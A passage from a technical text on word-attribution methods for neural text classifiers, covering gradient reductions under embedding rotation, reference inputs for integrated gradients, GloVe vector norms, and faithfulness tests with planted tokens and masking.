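$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

They report that LRP gives different attributions for the two networks, but this depends on how the rule treats the constant −1. At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, the rule given above assigns 3 and −1 in both networks. These sum to 2, although the output is 1. A variant in Arras et al. (2017) divides the constant equally among a unit's inputs, so that the attributions sum to the output. It assigns 2.5 and −1.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second.

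With two classes, explaining the probability instead of the logit multiplies all gradients in a text by the same factor, $p(1-p)$, so the ranking of the words stays the same. With integrated gradients, this factor varies along the path, so the ranking can change. In the experiments by Bastings and colleagues, integrated gradients was the only gradient method for which the choice made a noticeable difference.

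### Which word scores survive a rotation

Rotating all word vectors, together with the weights that multiply them, leaves every prediction unchanged. An explanation that changes under such a rotation must partly reflect the arbitrary axes of the embedding table. If $R$ is the rotation, a word's vector becomes $Rx_i$ and its gradient becomes $Rg_i$. Rotations preserve lengths and dot products:

$$\lVert Rg_i\rVert = \lVert g_i\rVert, \qquad (Rg_i)\cdot(Rx_i) = g_i\cdot x_i$$

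The gradient's length and gradient times input therefore stay the same when the embedding space is rotated. Integrated gradients with a dot product also stays the same if the reference vectors are rotated too.

Several other common reductions are not safe. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares the mean of a word's coordinate scores with the length of the vector they form. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) sums the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates. *GlobEnc* (2022) multiplies the gradient and the word's vector coordinate by coordinate, then takes the length of the resulting vector instead of summing its coordinates.

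To see what a rotation does to them, we can replace "film" in the averaging example with "plot" and give "plot" the vector (1, 2). This vector is long but at right angles to $u$, so "plot" contributes nothing. A rotation by about 37 degrees turns $u$ into (2.2, 0.4), "great" into (0.90, 0.30), "boring" into (−0.78, 0.04) and "plot" into (−0.4, 2.2).

| Word score | Before: great | Before: boring | Before: plot | After: great | After: boring | After: plot |
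|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.700 | −0.567 | 0 | 0.700 | −0.567 | 0 |
| Gradient, length | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.433 |
| Gradient, absolute sum | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Coordinate-wise product, length | 0.608 | 0.433 | 0.943 | 0.661 | 0.572 | 0.415 |

The length of the coordinate-wise product ranks "plot" as the most important word before the rotation and the least important after it, although the word's exact contribution is zero in both cases. This length equals the size of the exact contribution only if the gradient lies along a single axis, in which case the scores would be 0.700, 0.567 and 0.

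The mean of the gradient measures how the classifier's output changes if every coordinate of a word's vector rises by the same amount, a direction that has no particular connection with the word. In the example, it gives "boring" a positive score. In *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020) similarly found that, for an LSTM that classified medical notes, the summed gradient and the dot product often had opposite signs for the same word. The signs of the dot product matched the rule behind the labels.

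Rotation can also change how the absolute sum ranks words with different gradients. Two words with the gradients (1, 0) and (0.7, 0.6) have absolute sums of 1 and 1.3. After the same rotation, the sums are 1.4 and 1.1, while the lengths stay at 1 and 0.92. The problem is usually smaller with 300 coordinates. If a gradient's coordinates are normally distributed around zero, their absolute sum is close to 13.8 times the gradient's length for every word, so the two scores rank words almost identically. The absolute sum is therefore a tolerable substitute for the length, unlike the mean.

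Work outside text classification suggests how large such effects can be. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026), which explains networks that predict quantities such as rotations, reports that one of its maps changes by about 11% of its range when the axes turn by 30 degrees. That map also processes each coordinate separately before combining them. *Covariance Eigenspace Provides Latent Attribution of Longitudinal Effects in Brain Age Gap* (2026) computes integrated gradients for brain scans in rotated coordinates. The scores of single coordinates depend on the axes, but the sum over a group of directions depends only on the space they span. The 300 coordinates of one word form such a group, so the word's total score is meaningful even though the scores of its individual coordinates are not.

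### Choosing a reduction

Gradient times input has a further advantage over the gradient's length. Stretching the embedding space as well as rotating it, and adjusting the weights to compensate, leaves the dot product unchanged but changes the length. Niwarthana and colleagues warn that attributions computed on embeddings can differ between networks that compute the same function. For gradient times input, and for integrated gradients with a zero reference, a linear change to the table cannot cause this difference, but a shift or a non-linear change can. A non-linear change turns a straight path in one table into a curve in the other.

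A weakness of gradient times input is its sensitivity to shifts in the input. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows with images that adding a constant to all inputs, and correcting for it inside the network, changes gradient times input but not the gradients. In the averaging example, adding (0.5, 0) to every word vector and lowering the constant $b$ by 1 leaves all predictions on complete texts unchanged. But gradient times input rises by 0.333 for each of the three words, and "film" now appears favourable. The dot product measures contributions relative to the zero vector, so it is meaningful only to the extent that the zero vector is a meaningful reference.

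The dot product is the better choice for finding which words pushed a prediction up or down. It can be used with the plain gradient or, if the network may have flat regions, with integrated gradients. The gradient's length shows only where the network is sensitive. If a tool reports only positive numbers for words, it has taken a length or an absolute value, and its colours do not show which class a word supports.

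Averaging the coordinate-wise product is safe, because the average is the dot product divided by 300, and dividing every word's score by the same number doesn't change their order. Atanasova and colleagues found that the average did worse in their tests than the length of the product. This must be because positive and negative products cancel in the average, not because averaging smooths out the differences between values, as they suggest. An averaging classifier relies on this cancellation to give "plot" a score of zero. Results also vary between networks. Bastings and colleagues found that the gradient's length worked best for BERT but poorly for LSTMs on GloVe vectors.

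### Learned masks, learned explainers and rewritten texts

Several recent methods try to reduce the computation that explanations require or avoid the odd inputs that some of them create. In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) train a second network to produce a mask, which is one number between 0 and 1 for each token. They multiply each token's embedding by its number, which shortens the vector but keeps its direction. Rotating the embeddings does not affect such a mask, because shortening and rotating a vector give the same result in either order. The mask is also closely related to gradient times input, which is the derivative of the logit with respect to these numbers when all of them are 1.

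The classifier stays fixed while the second network learns to produce masks under four penalties. The masked text should still get the right label, while the inverse mask, which keeps only what the first one hides, should lead to no clear prediction. The mask should also cover neither too much nor too little of the text, and neighbouring tokens should have similar mask values. This similarity makes the highlighted passages easier to read, but it can also cause a token to be highlighted merely because its neighbours matter.

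Berman and colleagues tested the method on DNA sequences rather than ordinary text. Training took 38 passes of about 20 minutes each, after which an explanation needs only one run of the second network. With the masks, accuracy at identifying an organism's genus fell only from 71.7% to 69.9%. When they rounded the mask values to 0 or 1, accuracy fell to 40.9%. The classifier was evidently still using tokens that the mask had reduced but not removed, so a low mask value does not mean that a token is irrelevant. In an averaging classifier the values would be easier to interpret, because halving a word's vector halves its contribution.

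*PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) saves computation by training a small network to predict the scores of LIME or of SHAP, a package that estimates Shapley values. The network learns to match these scores, including their mistakes, on about 400 sentences per class. It does this by comparing BERT's vector for each word with BERT's vector for the whole sentence. It needs no altered copies of new sentences, reduces the time per explanation by a factor of about 100, and agrees with LIME and SHAP in about 92% of cases.

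The method depends on BERT's word vectors, which already reflect the surrounding text. With static vectors, the small network would have to rely on the sentence vector to detect that "good" follows "not". The method also offers less benefit for a small static-vector classifier, where gradient times input takes only one forward and one backward pass.

LIME removes random words from a text, which leaves fragments such as "movie bad", and a classifier trained on whole sentences may respond to them unpredictably. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to fill the gaps. The remaining words stay as they are, and each pattern of gaps yields exactly one new text. This restriction is meant to improve on an earlier method that paraphrased freely and so changed several things at once. Half of the new texts should keep the predicted label, and half should reverse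 it.

Fluent replacements change what the scores measure. Suppose the language model replaces "boring" in "great boring film" with a word that scores +2. The logit of the averaging classifier rises by 1.23, whereas replacing "boring" with a zero vector raises it by only 0.57. The score now measures the difference between "boring" and its replacement, and for half of the texts the language model generated that replacement to reverse the label. Mihaila and colleagues also favour words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, when placing the gaps, so the method partly assumes in advance which words matter.

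They use only 20 rewritten texts per explanation to limit the cost. For a sentence of 20 words, the regression then has more unknowns than observations, so the coefficients also depend on its penalty on large values. Their evaluation compares the scores with words that people marked as important, so it measures plausibility. A method that lets a language model decide which words carry the sentiment could do well even where the classifier relies on something else.

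## What counts as the absence of a word

An attribution compares a prediction with what the classifier would have predicted without a particular word. A classifier has no input that means "no word here", so whoever computes the attribution must choose a substitute, called the reference input. The usual choices are a vector of zeros, the padding vector, the vector for unknown words, an average of many word vectors, or deleting the word from the text. These choices can give different explanations of the same prediction, and the standard argument for the zero vector is weak when the word vectors are pretrained.

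### Removing "boring" in different ways

In the averaging example, the words of "great boring film" score 2.1, −1.7 and 0, which average to a logit of 0.133. Replacing "boring" with a zero vector raises the logit by 0.567, to 0.700. Deleting the word raises it by 0.917, to 1.05, because the classifier divides the score of "great" by two instead of three.

For the other candidates, suppose that the unknown-word vector is (0.2, 0.1), which scores 0.3, and that the average vector is (−0.1, 0.2), which scores −0.4. The attributions are then:

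| Reference | great | boring | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 0.700 | −0.567 | 0 |
| Unknown-word vector | 0.600 | −0.667 | −0.100 |
| Average vector | 0.833 | −0.433 | 0.133 |
| Deletion | 0.983 | −0.917 | −0.067 |

With a fixed reference vector $r$, the attribution of word $i$ is $(u\cdot x_i - u\cdot r)/n$. Changing $r$ shifts every word's attribution by the same amount. The ranking of the words stays the same, but "film" can be neutral, slightly favourable or slightly unfavourable depending on $r$.

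Deletion works differently. If $s_i = u\cdot x_i$ is the score of word $i$, $\bar{s}$ the average score in the text and $z_{-i}$ the logit without the word, then

$$z - z_{-i} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{n-1}$$

Deletion therefore measures each word against the average of its own text, and the attributions always add up to zero. In "great superb", deleting "superb" raises the logit from 1.95 to 2.1, so "superb" is marked as unfavourable even though it is praise. This correctly describes how the classifier reacts to the deletion, but few readers of a highlighted text would expect it.

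Programs that process several texts at once fill up the shorter ones with a padding token. Replacing a word with padding is the same as deleting it if the program leaves padding out of the average, and the same as using the zero vector if the program counts padding and the padding vector is zero. In some networks, training changes the padding vector, which then has a score of its own.

The unknown-word vector has the advantage that the classifier may have been trained with it. But if the developer filled the vector with random numbers and froze it, the classifier's score for it is arbitrary, and that arbitrary amount becomes part of every word's attribution.

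### The argument for the zero vector

Sundararajan and colleagues set two requirements for a reference input. The model's output for it should be close to zero, so that the attributions account for the prediction itself, and it should contain no signal. A black image meets both requirements. Sundararajan and colleagues explain that a near-zero output isn't enough, because a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture can give it a score of zero for "elephant", and attributions measured against that picture would partly reflect the change.

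For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends the zero vector as the reference, while conceding that it isn't a valid input. The paper argues that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, which makes the zero vector the limiting case of an unimportant word. It uses this reference to explain a convolutional network of Kim's design that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. The attributions picked out sensible cues, such as "how many" for numbers, but also showed that the network treated "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

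The argument assumes that training on the task shaped the vectors. In an averaging classifier, the training steps roughly cancel out for a word like "film", which is about equally common in favourable and unfavourable reviews. If its vector started close to zero, it stays short while those of "great" and "boring" grow. But if it started as a GloVe vector, it keeps roughly its GloVe length. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't by itself shorten the vectors of unimportant words, although weight decay would push in that direction. With frozen embeddings, the task doesn't affect vector length, and an irrelevant word can have a long vector, like "plot" in the rotation example.

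GloVe's own training might still have put the zero vector in a meaningful place. Its objective doesn't require this, however. One can add the same vector $c$ to every word vector and let the neighbours' constants absorb the change:

$$(w_i + c)\cdot\tilde{w}_k + b_i + (\tilde{b}_k - c\cdot\tilde{w}_k) = w_i\cdot\tilde{w}_k + b_i + \tilde{b}_k$$

The loss is the same for every $c$, so the objective does not determine the position of zero or the direction of the axes. Both depend on the starting values and the optimiser.

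### What the length of a word vector reflects

Even so, short vectors might in practice belong to words that carry little information. The evidence comes mainly from word2vec. In *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words*, Schakel and Wilson (2015) trained word2vec on about 29,000 titles and abstracts from theoretical physics. Vector length rose with a word's frequency up to about 30 occurrences and then fell. Very common words had short vectors. The vector for "the", for example, had a length of 1.49.

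Frequency alone did not determine the length of a word's vector. "June" occurred 73 times and had a length of 5.95, one of the highest in the vocabulary, because it nearly always appeared in the same kind of sentence, about the date of a school or conference. "May" occurred 2,229 times, mostly as a verb in varied contexts, and had a length of 2.23. In this corpus, length reflects how distinctive a word's contexts are. It does not measure importance for a task, since "June" would be of little help in classifying sentiment.

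Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, made this idea precise for skip-gram. They measured how much a word reveals about its neighbours by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the distribution of words near $w$ with the distribution in the whole corpus:

$$\mathrm{KL}(w) = \sum_{w'} p(w'\mid w)\,\log\frac{p(w'\mid w)}{p(w')}$$

The value is 0.04 for "the", whose neighbours are much like the corpus as a whole, and 10.31 for "dicrostonyx", a genus of lemmings. Among words that occurred more than 1,000 times in a corpus of 17 million words, this value accounted for 83% of the variation in squared vector length, while a word's rarity alone accounted for about 40%.

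That looks like support for the zero vector, but the theory behind the result points elsewhere. Let $\bar{u}$ be the average of all word vectors, weighted by how often each word occurs. Oyama and colleagues derive

$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(w) \approx (u_w - \bar{u})^{\top}G\,(u_w - \bar{u})$$

where $u_w$ is the vector of word $w$ and the matrix $G$ describes the spread of the context vectors. The information is zero at $\bar{u}$, so a word that reveals nothing about its neighbours lies near the weighted average, close to words like "the" and "of". In a related experiment with word2vec, *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* (2015) examined a meaningless pseudoword, and its vector was not zero either.

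The link between vector length and information also depends on thorough training. When Oyama and colleagues trained on Wikipedia for 10 passes instead of 100, the link no longer held, and rare words had shorter vectors. They confirmed the link in published skip-gram and fastText vectors but did not test GloVe.

### Length in GloVe

For GloVe, even the direction of the relationship between vector length and word frequency is uncertain. In *Zipfian Whitening*, Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) contrast two theories. Long vectors belong to informative words in models like skip-gram, but to frequent words in a 2016 model by Arora and colleagues, where $\lVert w\rVert^2 = 2d\,(\log p(w) + \log Z)$. Here $p(w)$ is the word's probability, $d$ is the number of coordinates and $Z$ is a constant. Under the 2016 model, the rarest words have the shortest vectors, so the zero vector would stand for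 extreme rarity.

GloVe doesn't have to follow either theory. A method that Arora and colleagues based on theirs, which *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* (2015) sets beside GloVe, fits each log count by $\lVert v_w + v_{w'}\rVert^2 + Z$. Multiplied out, this is

$$\lVert v_w\rVert^2 + \lVert v_{w'}\rVert^2 + 2\,v_w\cdot v_{w'} + Z$$

The squared lengths appear where GloVe has the constants $b_i$ and $\tilde{b}_k$. These constants can account for how common a word is, so GloVe's vector lengths can reflect something else.

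Few studies have measured vector length in GloVe. In *On the Curious Case of ℓ2 norm of Sense Embeddings*, Zhou and Bollegala (2022) trained GloVe on text in which people had labelled the sense of each word, so each sense got its own vector. Squared length rose with the logarithm of a sense's frequency, with a correlation of 0.44. Skip-gram gave the same correlation on the same text, which suggests that corpus size matters more here than the method. Most of the ambiguous words in the corpus occur fewer than 30 times, and Schakel and Wilson also found that length rises with frequency in that range.

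Yokoi and colleagues looked at the 500 most frequent words in a published GloVe table. A vector's length tracked the word's information content only after they subtracted the average vector and rescaled the space, weighting both steps by word frequency. The same procedure without the weights did not produce the pattern. So in downloaded vectors, a short length is not a reliable sign of an uninformative word, and the argument of Sundararajan and colleagues doesn't apply to a classifier that keeps these vectors frozen.

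### The average word as a reference

If zero has no special meaning in GloVe, an obvious alternative is the average vector, which can be either plain or weighted by word frequency. The plain average counts every vocabulary entry once, and most entries are rare. When Yokoi and colleagues sampled words at random from the vocabulary, they got words like "rubato" and "skookum", but when they sampled from running text, they got mostly words like "the", "of" and "two". The two averages can be far apart. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) found that GloVe vectors of similarly frequent words tend to point in similar directions, while those of common and rare words do not.

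The weighted average appears to be the better centre. Yokoi and colleagues tested this on a benchmark that compares the similarity of sentence vectors with people's ratings. The original GloVe vectors scored 46.2, compared with 45.2 after subtracting the plain average and 52.3 after subtracting the weighted average. Scores improved further when the word frequencies came from the benchmark's own sentences, which suggests that someone explaining a classifier should use word frequencies from the texts it is meant to classify.

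An average reference also makes gradient times input insensitive to a constant shift of all word vectors, because the average shifts by the same amount and $x_i - r$ stays the same. But the attribution then measures how a word differs from the average word in these texts, so a word with a score of zero, like "film", can get a positive or negative value.

### Paths that stay near real words

Integrated gradients needs a reference and a path from it to the actual text. The point halfway between the zero vector and "great" is (0.45, −0.15), which need not be near any word's vector. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, object that a network trained only on real word vectors may behave oddly at such points, so its gradients there are a poor basis for an explanation.

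Their method replaces the straight line with a series of steps close to real words. Starting from the word's own vector, it searches the nearest neighbours for an anchor word. Each coordinate of the next point must lie between the word's value and the reference's, so the method replaces any anchor coordinate outside that range with a value slightly closer to the reference than the word's own. It then searches again from the anchor. One version picks the neighbour that needs the smallest correction, and the other picks the one with the most coordinates already in range.

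None of this matters for an averaging classifier with a linear output, because the gradient is the same everywhere, so every path gives the same attributions. The objection is still fairly weak when there are hidden layers after the average, since such a network is trained on averages of word vectors and rarely on the vector of a single word. It has more force for convolutional networks and LSTMs, which process the word vectors directly.

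The coordinate rule brings back the problem of arbitrary axes. With a zero reference, "superb" at (0.8, −0.2) is a valid step on the way to "great" at (0.9, −0.3). After the earlier rotation of about 37 degrees, "superb" is at (0.76, 0.32) and "great" is at (0.90, 0.30). The second coordinate of "superb" is now outside the range from 0 to 0.30, so the method would alter it. Two networks with identical predictions can therefore get different paths and different attributions. This doesn't happen with the straight line as long as the reference rotates too.

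Sanyal and Ren tested the method on three transformers and three sets of film reviews, and it did better than ordinary integrated gradients in eight of the nine combinations. In one combination, replacing the 20% of words with the highest attributions with padding lowered the log probability of the predicted class by 1.26 for the best version of their method and by 0.95 for ordinary integrated gradients. But on long IMDB reviews, choosing anchors at random from the whole vocabulary increased the drop from 0.45 to 0.83, and the best search reached only 0.88, so most of that gain did not depend on finding a suitable neighbour. The test also uses padding to stand for missing words, so it can't show whether padding is a good reference.

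Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, point out that a path built from neighbour to neighbour can drift away from both ends and space its points unevenly. They first place evenly spaced points on the straight line, then look for an anchor word near each one. On the same model and film-review sentences, the drop in log probability grew from 1.23 to 1.65. But they also changed the reference from the padding token to the mask token, which stands for a hidden word in BERT's training, so the new path may not account for the whole increase.

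Both methods should satisfy completeness, meaning that the attributions sum to the change in output, but the approximation is rough. For BERT on IMDB reviews, the median gap between the two was 110% with the older method and 15% with the uniform one, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues recommend staying within 5%. Sanyal and Ren had reported gaps of about 5% for a smaller transformer, but Sinha Roy and Kundu found 33% for the same model, so the two teams must have run or measured the method differently.

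### Four references compared on a transformer

Sinha Roy and Kundu chose the mask token because the model's output for a text made only of masks is close to zero. At 50 tokens it was 0.08, compared with 0.69 for padding alone. A larger comparison in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) favours a different choice. It tested zero vectors, mask tokens, padding tokens and the average of all input vectors on tweets, film reviews and personal stories. The model being explained was based on the transformer RoBERTa and rates how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals.

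Aghababaei and colleagues compared four ways to represent an absent word. They removed the highest-scoring words, or kept only those, and recorded the change in output. The choice of representation made little difference. The mask token was consistently the worst by a small margin, and the other three were about equal. They chose the zero vector, mainly because the model's output for it was the closest to zero at most text lengths.

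RoBERTa's word vectors were trained with the rest of the network, so this result is weak evidence about a classifier built on frozen GloVe vectors. Static embedding tables also have no mask token. For such a classifier, it is safer to compute attributions with both the zero vector and the frequency-weighted average, and to call a word favourable or unfavourable only if its attribution has the same sign in both.

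## Whether word explanations are faithful: the tests and their results

For an averaging classifier with a linear output, one can check an attribution against the exact contribution of each word. LSTMs have no such reference, so researchers have tested explanations by planting words that decide the label, masking the words an explanation ranks highest, comparing the highlighted words with those people marked, and asking people to work with the explanations. For LSTMs on GloVe vectors, the results conflict. Gradient times input finds planted words well but ranks low in the best-known study that uses masking and human annotations. The planted-word tests are better evidence, because the experimenters know which words decide the label.

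### Planting the answer

Bastings and colleagues made classifiers rely on tokens that the researchers had chosen. They used three English datasets with two labels each: single sentences from film reviews, full IMDB reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments, 9% of which are toxic. They copied randomly chosen texts from each dataset, inserted artificial tokens at random positions in the copies, and labelled each copy according to its inserted tokens. Adding the copies enlarged each dataset by 20%.

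They planted three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, the token "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1. In the second, these tokens indicate the label only if the token "contoken" is also in the text. In the third, "#0" and "#1" both occur, and whichever comes first determines the label. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted single tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so neither token reliably indicated the label on its own.

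Two checks confirmed that the classifiers used the shortcuts. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, every LSTM trained on the enlarged data scored at least 99.8%. LSTMs trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts revealed the label. Average accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points. A faithful explanation of a text with a shortcut should therefore rank the planted tokens first.

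The table shows precision for the LSTM, which is the share of planted tokens that a method ranked at the top (first for single tokens, in the top two for pairs). The LSTM's embeddings started as GloVe vectors and were fine-tuned. Integrated gradients used the logit and a zero baseline, and LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each text.

| Dataset and shortcut | Gradient, length | Gradient, mean | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | LIME |
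|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences, single token | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film sentences, token in context | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Film sentences, ordered pair | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| IMDB, single token | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
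| Comments, single token | 0.37 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Comments, token in context | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Comments, ordered pair | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

A random ranking never scores above 0.10. Gradient times input and LIME both found every single-token shortcut. The gradient's length worked for single tokens in film reviews, but when the shortcut was a pair of tokens, it usually found only one of them. The mean of the gradient did worst overall, as expected, because it depends on the arbitrary axes of the embedding table. Integrated gradients had the highest average score, but not the highest score in every row. All these results come from one training run per case, so small differences mean little.

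Bastings and colleagues also measured how far down the ranking one has to go to find all the planted tokens. For gradient times input, which scored 0.35, the average was 212 words, compared with 161 for a random ranking and 22 for a ranking by the gradient's length. Noise alone would have given a figure near 161. At least one of the two tokens must often have received a negative score, which put it near the bottom, even though the classifier needed both. Someone looking for shortcuts in an LSTM should therefore inspect both ends of a signed ranking.

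For BERT, the results were almost reversed. The gradient's length had a precision of 0.87 to 1.00 across the nine cases, while gradient times input had only 0.29 to 0.59. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because each layer also passes its input on unchanged. Gradient times input probably did poorly because it measures the effect of lengthening the input vector, which changes almost nothing in BERT, since BERT rescales each input vector to a standard size before processing it. That would also explain why integrated gradients with a zero reference had exactly the same precision as gradient times input in all nine cases. An LSTM on GloVe vectors has no such rescaling step, so advice based on BERT does not apply to it.

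### Which reference input found the tokens

The planted tokens can also be used to compare reference inputs. For the LSTM, integrated gradients averaged 0.88 with the zero vector, 0.84 with the unknown-word vector and 0.82 with padding, but the order varied. For a token in context, the three references scored 0.95, 0.71 and 0.68 on comments, and 0.72, 0.87 and 0.77 on film sentences. These results give no general reason to prefer one reference. Raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made hardly any difference.

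LIME can remove words by deleting them or by replacing them with the unknown-word token. With 3,000 altered copies per text, this choice made almost no difference on average. The number of copies mattered more, up to a point. For a token in context in IMDB reviews, precision rose from 0.50 with 100 copies to 0.66 with 1,000, and 3,000 copies brought no further gain.

For BERT, the choice of reference had a larger effect. For film sentences with a single planted token, precision was 0.29 with the zero vector, 0.71 with the mask token and 0.79 with padding. On IMDB reviews, precision was 0.99 with the mask token and 0.28 with padding.

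### Where the planted tokens got their vectors

Bastings and colleagues chose tokens that did not occur in the datasets and added them to the vocabulary. They do not say what vectors these tokens started with, though they were probably random. Training could change the vectors whatever their starting values, and about a sixth of the training texts contained a shortcut. The vectors of the planted tokens therefore largely reflect the labels, unlike those of most words in a GloVe table.

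This limits the test in three ways. First, it may overrate methods that measure against the zero vector, because that reference is most plausible when the labels have shaped the word vectors. Second, the test does not cover frozen embeddings. Third, the planted tokens have no neighbours. If a classifier on GloVe vectors learns that one actor's name signals praise, the names of similar actors will probably have some of the same effect, because their vectors are similar. An explanation then has to identify a group of words that each have a small influence, rather than one token with a large influence.

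Bastings and colleagues mention a variant that would avoid some of these problems, in which the shortcut is an existing word and the training data contain no counterexamples. For instance, one could remove every favourable review that contains "not". The word would then start from its GloVe vector, and one could also run the test with frozen embeddings.

### Five properties and no known answer

Atanasova and colleagues used ordinary data, in which nobody knows the right explanation, and measured five properties that a good explanation might have:

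- The highest-scoring words should match those that people marked as reasons for the label.
- Masking words in order of their scores should quickly lower the classifier's performance. The study calls this property faithfulness.
- The scores should make it possible to predict how confident the classifier is.
- If two trained copies of a network process a text in a similar way internally, their explanations should be similar.
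- If one network processes two texts in a similar way, the explanations of the two texts should be similar.

The tests covered BERT and two kinds of network initialised with GloVe vectors, convolutional networks and LSTMs. Each network was trained five times. The largest of the three datasets has about 549,000 training examples, each a pair of sentences, and the classifier decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The other two are 1,399 long film reviews and about 22,000 tweets, sorted by sentiment. The GloVe networks had F1 scores of 0.73 to 0.79, except for the LSTM on film reviews, which scored 0.57.

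The table gives the results for sentence pairs. The overall score averages all the properties on a scale from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The masking score summarises how well the classifier performs as more words are masked, so lower is better. The study gives a single masking figure for random rankings.

| Word score | Overall, convolutional | Overall, LSTM | Masking, convolutional | Masking, LSTM |
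|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.875 | 0.800 | 34.2 | 38.3 |
| Gradient, average | 0.853 | 0.795 | 34.3 | 38.3 |
| Coordinate-wise product, length | 0.881 | 0.820 | 31.6 | 38.0 |
| Coordinate-wise product, average | 0.576 | 0.432 | 47.1 | 49.5 |
| Occlusion | 0.554 | 0.609 | 54.3 | 54.7 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.460 | 0.606 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| LIME | 0.571 | 0.759 | 56.2 | 51.9 |
| Random | 0.209 | 0.166 | 56.1 | 56.1 |

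Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient-based explanations work best for all three kinds of network. But one of these methods, which averages the coordinate-wise product of gradient and input, does worse on the LSTM than everything except the random ranking. It ranks words exactly as gradient times input does, and gradient times input found every single planted token in the LSTMs of Bastings and colleagues.

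### Why the two studies disagree

Four of the nine scores in the study can never be negative. In every combination of network and dataset, each of these four did better in the masking test than all five scores that can be negative.

The average of the plain gradient seems to break this pattern, because an average can be negative, but this one was almost certainly taken over absolute values. The evidence comes from comparing it with guided backpropagation on BERT. Guided backpropagation alters gradients only at ReLU units, and BERT uses a smooth function instead of ReLU, so its gradients should be unchanged. On sentence pairs, the lengths of the two gradients do have the same masking score, 38.0, but their averages score 53.4 with guided backpropagation and 38.0 without it. Averaging absolute values would account for this difference, because it ranks words in nearly the same order as the length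 does. It would also explain why the average of the plain gradient looks so good here and so poor in the planted-token test.

A masking test should favour signed scores, which separate words that support the correct label from words that oppose it. In a favourable review, masking "great" makes the classifier less certain of the correct label, while masking "boring" makes it more certain. Masking supporting words first and opposing words last should therefore lower performance fastest. Occlusion should do especially well, because it ranks words by the effect of removing them. Yet for the convolutional network on tweets, where lower is better, occlusion scored 61.2, gradient times input 64.5 and LIME 65.8, all worse than the 56.5 of a random ranking. Weak explanations would score close to random, not clearly above it. The test may have used scores for the wrong class or in the wrong direction.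 Whatever the cause, the low rank of gradient times input in this test is poor evidence that the method is unfaithful.

The human annotations introduce a different problem. Atanasova and colleagues also computed explanations for untrained networks, which cannot have learned anything about the task. These are the agreement scores for the gradient's length in the LSTM:

| Dataset | Trained network | Untrained network | Random scores |
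|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 0.502 | 0.410 | 0.297 |
| Film reviews | 0.108 | 0.106 | 0.079 |
| Tweets | 0.710 | 0.546 | 0.573 |

On film reviews, the untrained network's explanations matched the human annotations almost as well as the trained network's did. On sentence pairs, they achieved more than half of the trained network's improvement over random scores. Explanations can therefore agree closely with human annotations without reflecting what the classifier learned. Atanasova and colleagues say that such agreement does not necessarily mean the word scores explain the predictions, but they still include it in the overall score.

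Both studies found that scoring words by gradient length works well for LSTMs on film reviews when one word matters most, so they conflict less than they first appear to. In the tests with planted word pairs, this method often missed the second of two decisive words. Integrated gradients is therefore the better-supported choice for an LSTM on GloVe vectors. Gradient times input is a quick alternative, but it can fail when words interact.

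### Classifiers that keep their answer without the text

Masking and deletion have a weakness even when the signs are right, because the classifier may behave strangely on the remaining text. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* with a procedure called input reduction. They scored every word by gradient times input, deleted the lowest-scoring word, and repeated both steps as long as the prediction stayed the same. Trying several deletion orders left even shorter texts.

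They applied it to models that answer questions about a passage, judge pairs of sentences, or answer questions about a picture. The first two feed GloVe vectors into bidirectional LSTMs. On average, this left only 2.3 words of a question about a passage or a picture, and 1.5 words of the second sentence in a pair. In one example, the first sentence describes a man and woman dancing in the street, and the second, "Two man is dancing on the street", contradicts it. When only "dancing" was left of the second sentence, the model still predicted a contradiction, though its confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.71.

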